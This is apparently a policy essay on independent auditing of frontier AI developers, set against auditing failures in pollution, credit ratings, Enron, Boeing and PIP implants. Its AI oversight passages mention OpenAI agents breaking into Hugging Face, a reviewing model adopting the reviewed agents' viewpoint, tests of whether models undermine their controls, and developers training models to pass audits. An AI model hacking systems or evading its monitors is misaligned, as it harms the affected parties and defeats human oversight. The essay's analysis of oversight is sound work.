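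At $1 million, a level 2 audit would cost as much as Illinois's largest fine for a first violation. If the state treated a skipped audit as a single first violation, the developer would pay no more in fines than it would have paid for the audit.

Even at level 2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. To drop that assumption, the auditor would have to know it had seen everything important, which Brundage and colleagues say is very hard because small, simple changes can have large consequences. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if large investments began soon. That now looks optimistic, since the inspections developers accepted in late 2026 were mostly short pilots with restricted access.

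Audits are also hard to staff, because they need specialists in AI, security and biology, and few organizations employ all three. Auditors have reason to avoid the riskiest systems, because a developer might sue if an honest report lowered its share price, and most auditors are much poorer than their clients.

AI auditing is very new. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work for METR, now count its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first level 1 audits.

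### One audit, from scope to published report

For example, a developer that claims its new model will not help anyone build a biological weapon might agree to a four-month audit at level 2.

The developer and auditor first agree on which claims, models and dates the audit will cover. The developer might offer its public chatbot, while the auditor also wants to examine the versions that the developer's own scientists use, some of which have no filter on biology. If the developer refuses, even a faultless audit could miss its most dangerous system. Brundage and colleagues would require the final report to list each exclusion and the reason for it, and would let the auditor widen its inquiry if it found something worrying.

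The auditor then hires biologists and security testers as subcontractors, but takes responsibility for the whole result. Its lead staff may not own shares in the developer, and everyone else on the audit has to disclose theirs. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a strict separation between auditing and consulting. They would allow some exceptions because many frontier AI experts hold shares in the companies. For example, a recent employee of the developer might do a narrow technical job but could not lead the audit. Fees can also bias an auditor that owns no shares.

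To run its tests, the team needs a version of the model with the safeguards removed. It also needs test logs, records of computing use and the minutes of the release decision. The developer has good reason to be careful with this material. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The team therefore works in a secure room at the developer's offices. The room also has to keep the tests hidden from the developer, which might otherwise train its next model to pass them.

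A developer can weaken an audit at this stage by answering requests slowly until the four months run out. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors adopt a rule from financial auditing and draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds access without a good reason.

Before testing starts, the auditor writes down its questions and pass mark so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. It repeats 20 of the developer's 200 biology tests. Eighteen results match, but two are worse than the developer reported. The auditor then learns from interviews and release records that a manager approved the model before the last safety test had finished, which testing the model could not have revealed.

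The developer sees a draft of the report and may correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. The auditor should record any other objections and its replies, so that readers can tell whether the developer persuaded it to drop a finding. Publication may also have to wait while the developer fixes problems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for this. A delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could use, but without a deadline, the developer could go on selling the model for months to customers who might not have bought it had they read the report.

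The board, senior executives and perhaps a regulator receive the full report, and the public gets a summary. The developer has another chance to narrow the result when the summary is prepared. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved what non-public information it could disclose. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor attest that a public summary is fair, and that disputes over redactions go to arbitration. In this example, a fair summary would include the facts that the auditor disagreed with two of the 20 results it checked and did not examine the internal versions, rather than reporting only that the developer "passed an independent audit".

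### The Hugging Face investigation

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows what outside inspection can cost and how much of it a developer may have to supply. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the conditions of the investigation unusually openly.

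OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and how they had reasoned. Most were far too long for the investigators to read in the time available, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. METR estimates that this work and its other experiments used about $400,000 of OpenAI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. The credits alone were worth as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole level 1 audit to cost.

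METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. It had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably have paid for the credits itself, but it would still have depended on OpenAI. At METR's request, OpenAI raised by a factor of ten the limit on how fast the investigators could use its models. The records were full of hacking, so OpenAI's filters had interfered with the analysis, and OpenAI switched them off too.

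OpenAI also set the dates under investigation. The agreed scope did not cover whether its safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went or whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. If the work had ended after the two days originally planned, METR would have had about a fifth of the records it eventually saw.

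The investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that its account was misleading. A rival company's model might have avoided this problem, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its records. An open model running on OpenAI's own computers might be a better choice.

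METR also admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. A legal right of access, like the one the FRONTIER Act would give licensed certifiers, would at least let investigators write a harsh report without fearing that the developer would refuse them access next time.

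### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made the same promise. Both companies had announced arrangements by mid-November, but the terms differed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of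 model architecture among these categories. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The non-profit Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. It set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

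| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | A handful of models, selected tests, past records and safety documents |
| Further information | Anthropic encourages staff to share it as they would with colleagues | OpenAI decides on each request |
| Veto | None | None over the report as a whole, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
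| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to comment | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

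The rule on internal models is probably the most serious restriction. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, it could report it to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings, but not to the public.

Anthropic's terms are more generous, but it can still redact a great deal. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also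 reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version of METR's report. Anthropic refused on 4 December because the redacted material could help other developers move faster. White (2026) accepted in the company's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a reason not to publish the material doesn't justify keeping it from Parliament. Byrne's argument seems right. If Anthropic fears a leak, it could instead show the evidence to the UK AI Security Institute, with which it already works.

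Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank cannot dismiss, METR stays only as long as Anthropic wants it there. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, partly for this reason. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR complained publicly about the redactions, which suggests that it can be a critic, but it cannot make Anthropic change anything.

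More evaluators may follow. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for embedded evaluation. It conceded that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A government could write these standards now, starting with a rule that no developer may stop an assessor from telling a public authority about a serious danger in an internal model.

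Embedded assessors also learn a great deal from talking with staff, but employees who are unsure which secrets they may share with an assessor have good reason to say little. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions with employees. For the most thorough audits, Brundage and colleagues also want protected channels for employees to report what a company has hidden, and rewards for those who do. An audit contract at any level should state exactly what staff may disclose and let assessors interview them without a manager present.

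## Choosing and paying the certifier

An assessor that reads every record and interviews staff in private may still soften its report if the developer decides whether to invite it back. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The scale runs from self-review up to an auditor with an enforceable right of access that is appointed and paid by someone other than the company. Most outside audits of algorithms fall in between, because the audited company pays a separate organization to do them.

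Under California's law and the FRONTIER Act, a developer couldn't offer an auditor a bonus for a good report, but it could usually hire a different auditor after a bad one. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor may fear losing access as well as fees, so even an unpaid evaluator such as METR has some reason to please developers.

### When a false pass pays

Suppose a certifier finds that a model's safeguards against biological misuse fall short of the standard. It can report the failure or issue a false pass. The false pass is more profitable when

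r × F > q × L

Here r is how much a bad report lowers the chance that the developer rehires the certifier, and F is the value of the future fees at stake. q is the chance that somebody detects the false pass, and L is what the certifier then loses through fines, lawsuits or the loss of its licence.

Suppose a bad report cuts the chance of rehiring by 40 percentage points (r = 0.4) and future fees are worth $5 million. Reporting honestly then costs the certifier $2 million on average. If being caught lying would cost it $10 million, the chance of detection must reach 20 per cent before lying stops being profitable. At 10 per cent, lying would cost it only $1 million on average, leaving it $1 million better off than if it had been honest.

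| Reform | What changes | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 20% |
| Regulator assigns the certifier | r falls from 0.4 to 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Certifier may not sell consulting to the same client | F falls from $5 million to $2.5 million | 10% |
| Heavier fines or loss of licence | L rises from $10 million to $20 million | 10% |
| More repeat inspections | q rises | Still 20%, but easier to reach |

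Paying certifiers more doesn't help by itself. If L consists mainly of lost business, doubling every fee doubles both F and L, so the chance of detection needed to deter lying stays at 20 per cent. But if the developer can't dismiss the certifier, higher fees mainly give the certifier more to lose by lying.

This calculation leaves out bribes and job offers, which a developer could still make to a certifier it didn't choose. It also assumes that a certifier knows when its report is false. Some psychologists think auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. If so, heavier penalties would achieve little, because a biased auditor would believe its own report.

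### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these reforms comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain highly polluting factories must submit a yearly report from an environmental auditor, and many choose and pay a private firm to write it. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

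Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Even so, factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Auditing a textile plant properly cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

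The sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
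3. Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, which are repeat inspections to see whether the first report was true. They made unannounced visits to check a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

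Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent.

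Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. Their behavior also suggests that auditors can be reasonably impartial when they have good reason to be.

The factories under the new system also responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14.

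Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished factories. When a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, over 70 per cent of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power or water. For factories less than 1.5 times over the limit, the figure was below 10 per cent. Factories seem to have cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to severe penalties. An honest audit of an AI developer may also achieve little if nobody acts on it.

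Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

#### What the experiment cannot separate

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts one by one. Reported pollution jumped in these factories just as the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

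Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. Back-checks would be weak if factories still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. A government that copied only the cheapest part would probably not get the same results.

#### What may not carry over to AI

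Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, whereas frontier AI has about a dozen developers and only a few qualified auditors. Random assignment works less well with so few, because a certifier that expects to be assigned to the same developer again in two years still has some reason to please it.

Random back-checks are also weaker when each auditor has few clients. If an auditor has 15 factories, each with a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, there is about a 96 per cent chance that inspectors will check at least one. For a certifier with two AI developers as clients, the chance is only 36 per cent. But a government with only a dozen developers to oversee could back-check part of every audit.

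AI audits are also harder to check than pollution audits. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods, but two red teams may honestly disagree about a model because one is more skilful or luckier. If a government team repeats one audit in five and recognises a false pass 80 per cent of the time, the chance of detection is 0.16, which is still too low in the example above. Certifiers should therefore keep their questions and the model's answers, so that a second team can distinguish a dishonest report from an unlucky one.

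Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and that over a longer period the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's business takes a long time to learn. Longer assignments seem right for frontier developers, whose systems are complicated and partly secret.

### When borrowers pay for their own ratings

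Credit ratings show more clearly what happens when the inspected company starts to pay. Investors used to pay the agencies for ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

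The average rise was only about a fifth of a rating category. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating, so a conflict of interest is the most likely explanation.

More recent evidence comes from loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls, so that a downgrade directly costs the paying client money. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade when it would cost the borrower more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was lower by 26 per cent of its average. The effect was stronger for clients that were potentially more profitable, as expected if r × F matters.

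Herpfer and Maturana found that the agencies still favoured their clients when companies were hit by a sharp fall in commodity prices, which everyone could see. This suggests that the favouritism wasn't simply a result of borrowers with more to lose being better at hiding bad news. S&P and Moody's later reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings before the 2008 crisis, but their behaviour in this market did not improve. A large penalty for past conduct may do little if agencies don't expect to be caught next time.

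The least informed buyers seem to suffer most. Banks that made these loans charged more when the agency had a greater conflict of interest, and they were more likely to sell such loans to other investors, who demanded less compensation. But *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) found that bond investors demand higher yields when the rating an issuer paid for is more favorable than one that investors paid for. A hospital or school that buys an AI system is unlikely to have a second, independent rating to compare.

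#### The defence of the issuer-pays model

Bonsall (2014) argues in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* that a contract between an agency and an issuer should help private information flow between them. This matters for AI, where much of the important evidence is secret. A developer may speak more freely to a certifier it has chosen, though a legal duty to provide records would make the certifier less dependent on the developer's goodwill.

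The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that the issuer-pays model still gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It observes that even among the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis, those with lower ratings defaulted more often. But agencies can rank securities correctly and still rate all of them too highly. Such leniency would be a serious fault in AI certification, where a developer either passes or fails.

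Reform may help even if issuers keep paying. *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness* (Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis, 2013) found that investor-paid agencies used to change their ratings before issuer-paid ones did, but that this lead weakened after American reforms between 2002 and 2006. Faster ratings are not necessarily less biased, though, and Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies kept favouring their clients until at least 2016.

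#### How assignment stalled in the United States

After the financial crisis, Congress came close to taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers. The U.S. Code (2010) directs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the problem and then set up a system that assigns rating agencies to complex securities such as bundles of mortgages. But the SEC must set up the system only as it "determines is necessary or appropriate".

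The SEC issued its report in December 2012. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) says SEC staff wanted more research before deciding, and according to the law firm Orrick, the SEC recommended a roundtable as the next step. Earlier that year the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, had counted seven alternative ways to pay rating agencies. Nobody had used any of them, and some of their designers saw little point in developing them further because regulators seemed uninterested.

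A legislature that wants a regulator to assign AI certifiers should put the duty and a starting date in the law. If it asks for a study first, the regulator may never start assigning them.

### Financial audit after Enron

The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client.

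Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act also restricted the other services auditors could sell to their audit clients. In the false-pass condition, these reforms raised the chance of detection and the loss if caught, and reduced the future fees a client could threaten to withdraw.

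After Enron, Congress still left companies paying their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act didn't require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. We therefore can't tell from the aftermath of Enron whether taking the choice of auditor away from companies would have worked better.

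Smaller reforms may still be worth copying, such as requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which this requirement improved financial audits. It puts the auditor's own reputation at risk and costs almost nothing.

### Five ways to choose and pay an AI certifier

| Option | Who chooses | Who pays | Effect on incentives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
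| Market rates | Developer | Developer | Leaves r and F as they are | An honest certifier can lose its client |
| Levy and pooled fund | Fund | Developers, through the fund | Lowers r | Developers may influence the fund |
| Assignment | Regulator | Developer or fund | Lowers r | Regulator may be weak or biased |
| Compulsory rotation | Developer | Developer | Limits F | Lenient certifiers can still win the next client |
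| Public funding | Government | Taxpayers | Lowers r | Budget cuts and political pressure |

**Market rates** are the easiest to introduce, and the main American proposals would typically rely on them. A possible safeguard is to limit the share of its income a certifier may earn from one client. Other professions often use 10 or 15 per cent as a benchmark. LawAI prefers compulsory insurance, because insurers would then risk their own money on the assessment.

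Brundage and colleagues doubt that those figures would suit frontier AI, and arithmetic supports their doubt. If two certifiers shared 12 developers equally and had no other clients, each developer would provide about 17 per cent of its certifier's income. Certifiers could meet the limit by also examining ordinary AI products, but small specialist organizations would find this difficult.

**A levy and pooled fund** would stop developers from paying certifiers directly. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that frontier companies contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that a leading company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose the assessors. Even $10 million would buy several audits at Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance.

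Koivula and Tlaie would ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund. This would be quick, but companies could stop contributing if they disliked the results. A compulsory levy would be safer. The fund must also control the choice of certifier, because a developer that can still pick one has almost as much influence as before, even if the fund pays.

Under **assignment**, the regulator could draw a certifier at random from a list of qualified ones and set the fee, while the developer would still pay. This might be enough for a government that cannot pass a levy, provided the developer couldn't delay payment or dismiss the certifier.

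Compulsory rotation limits how long a certifier can profit from one client. But Gujarat already capped auditors at three years per client when they were falsely reporting 29 per cent of pollution readings as within the legal limit. An auditor that has to leave one client needs to find another, and a reputation for leniency helps. Rotation would work better if a regulator also chose the next certifier.

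**Public funding** means that certifiers take no money from developers. It suits testing for nuclear and biological dangers, which government specialists may have to do anyway. But taxpayers would be paying to inspect very rich companies, and a new administration could cut the budget. A levy fixed in law would give certifiers a steadier income.

Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend a payment model because they find little evidence on the alternatives. They ask for progress by the end of 2026. By then, in the best-known new arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI had still each selected their own embedded assessors.

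### The case against assignment

An AI regulator that assigns certifiers at random could keep a separate list for each specialism, because a firm that is good at finding bias in hiring software might know nothing about virology. In Gujarat, the researchers used only auditors that the regulator had certified for that class of factory. An AI certifier could hire subcontractors for any other skills it needed.

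A regulator that assigns certifiers to developers can also avoid the difficulty METR had when it used OpenAI's own model to study OpenAI's agents. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that when a certifier's tools run on the developer's model, the two are likely to share blind spots. The regulator could therefore choose a certifier that uses a different model.

Security is a more serious objection. A developer would have to show its secrets to an organization that it didn't choose, which might also work for a rival or have poor defences against hackers. The regulator should test certifiers' security before putting them on the list, and the most sensitive material can stay in a secure room at the developer's offices. A developer should also be able to object to a particular certifier, but only for a reason that the regulator accepts, because an unlimited veto would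 let it reject strict certifiers until it got a lenient one.

Assignment may also weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark count on to produce better methods, because a certifier has less reason to improve if the regulator hands out the work equally. But competition for clients may reward lower quality. Herpfer and Maturana cite research showing that the quality of S&P's and Moody's credit ratings fell when a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger rival.

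A regulator can keep some competition by giving more work to certifiers that do well in back-checks, or by paying them more, as in Gujarat. It could also hide known faults in test models and reward the certifiers that find them. Certifiers would then compete for the regulator's approval rather than the developer's. This requires a regulator that can recognise good work. Otherwise, assigning certifiers to developers would protect mediocre certifiers from better rivals.

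Some supporters of private certification accept that competition suits some schemes better than others. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It adds that a competitive market fits the voluntary schemes more naturally.

For frontier developers, the most promising arrangement is for a regulator to assign a certifier for one fixed term of perhaps three years, with a compulsory levy paying for the work. The certifier would have time to learn the developer's systems, and because the term could not be renewed, it would have no incentive to please the developer to keep the contract. A government institute could then recheck part of every audit.

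Nobody has tried this in AI, and there are too few frontier developers for a good experiment. But thousands of companies use AI to screen job applicants or decide on loans. A state that requires audits of those systems could assign certifiers to a random half of the companies, let the others choose their own, and recheck the audits in both groups.

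## Supervising the certifiers and preventing capture

A government can recheck certifiers' work only if it employs people who can recognise a bad audit and officials who will act on what they find. Agencies that hand inspection to private bodies can end up short of both.

A reasonable decision to leave routine inspection to certifiers can eventually leave an agency unable to use its legal powers over them. Suppose a state agency that makes this decision employs 20 AI specialists. The certifiers pay better, so ten of the specialists leave to work for them. The other ten spend their days reading reports instead of testing models, and after five years few of them could run a red team. When a report looks too favourable, the agency has to ask a rival certifier whether to believe it. It could revoke the first certifier's licence, but no other certifier has room for the clients.

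### How capture works

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit because they have more at stake than anyone else. If a rule costs 100 million people a dollar each and gives ten companies $10 million each, only the companies will hire lobbyists.

Stigler was mostly interested in rules that keep competitors out. In AI policy, experts seem to worry more that companies will escape regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts were mainly concerned about missing or weak rules, or rules that overemphasise some goals. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems officials discuss, and nine described companies managing the information that officials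 receive. These interviews suggest where capture might happen, but they don't show that companies have shaped any particular rule in their favour.

Dependence on industry for information is probably the hardest cause of capture to remove. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that companies can gain control of a rule by sending an agency more technical material than it can review, even if all of it is true. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and frontier AI has all three. Private certification can make the dependence worse, because the agency learns about a model from a certifier that learned about it from the developer.

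Capture can also happen when people move between the two sides, although the evidence is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers shortly before changing jobs. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher on companies, perhaps to show their skill. The difference may be that the analysts were judging the companies that later hired them. An AI agency should therefore be strictest about moves to a company that the official has recently inspected. Banning all moves would make recruitment hard because the field is so small. The first director of the US AI Safety Institute, for example, later joined Anthropic.

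OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts a much larger sum, more than $180 million, given by AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. The donors have different aims. One group, Leading the Future, opposes rules that it thinks would unduly slow AI development, while Anthropic gave at least $40 million to a group that opposes federal laws overriding state ones.

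Officials can also come to share the industry's assumptions without any pressure or reward. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and thinks it happens because regulators identify with the people they regulate, admire them or know them socially. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) suggests that scientists with large social media followings might gain a similar influence over AI policy, but says this needs more research. Suppose an agency's testers and a developer's engineers trained in the same laboratories and all believe that models cannot deceive their monitors. The testers would leave deception out of the tests in good faith, and rules about fees or job offers would not prevent this. The agency would need some reviewers from outside that circle, perhaps from biosecurity or accident investigation.

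### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing chose and managed the employees who approved much of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the FAA. A committee of the House of Representatives examined this arrangement in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they felt undue pressure.

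Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Missing information was only part of the problem. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a software fix, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and created penalties for managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must now disclose details of safety-critical systems, and their staff gained legal protection for reporting safety violations.

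The FAA had also taken back the final check on each finished aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. It was still doing these checks in January 2024, when a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had refitted the panel without the bolts that held it in place. An inspector at the end of the production line, whether from the FAA or Boeing, presumably can't see missing bolts behind a cabin wall. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA then limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month, and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026.

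The FAA returned the final check to Boeing in stages. From 29 September 2025, the company and the agency issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks, as the FAA (2025) had announced. According to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, the agency compared eight months of its own and Boeing's results and found them similar. On 20 July 2026, Boeing resumed issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA's administrator said government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production, which is sensible after the panel accident.

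Comparing results was a better way to restore the delegation than relying on Boeing's promises, but it was still a rather weak test. Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison, and the two teams examined different aircraft, so similar results might mean that both were careful or that both missed the same hidden faults. The comparison also did not cover the approval of new designs, where the FAA had missed the danger of MCAS. An AI regulator could do better by having a second team audit the same model and not telling the certifier which audits that team will repeat.

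### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. About 300,000 or more women received PIP implants. EU law required PIP to have a certifier (a notified body) approve its quality system and examine its design file, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do this.

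TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. TÜV never tested the implants or read the company's business records. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. PIP went into liquidation that month, and a court later sentenced its founder to four years in prison.

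The company had no money to compensate anyone, so patients sued TÜV. The courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV owed them anything:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV is liable |
| 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV is not liable |
| February 2017 | European Court of Justice | Notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but must investigate if they have evidence of a problem. National law decides whether patients can claim |
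| June 2017 | German Federal Court of Justice | Rejects a patient's claim for €40,000 |
| October 2018 | French Court of Cassation | Overturns the 2015 decision and sends the case to Paris |
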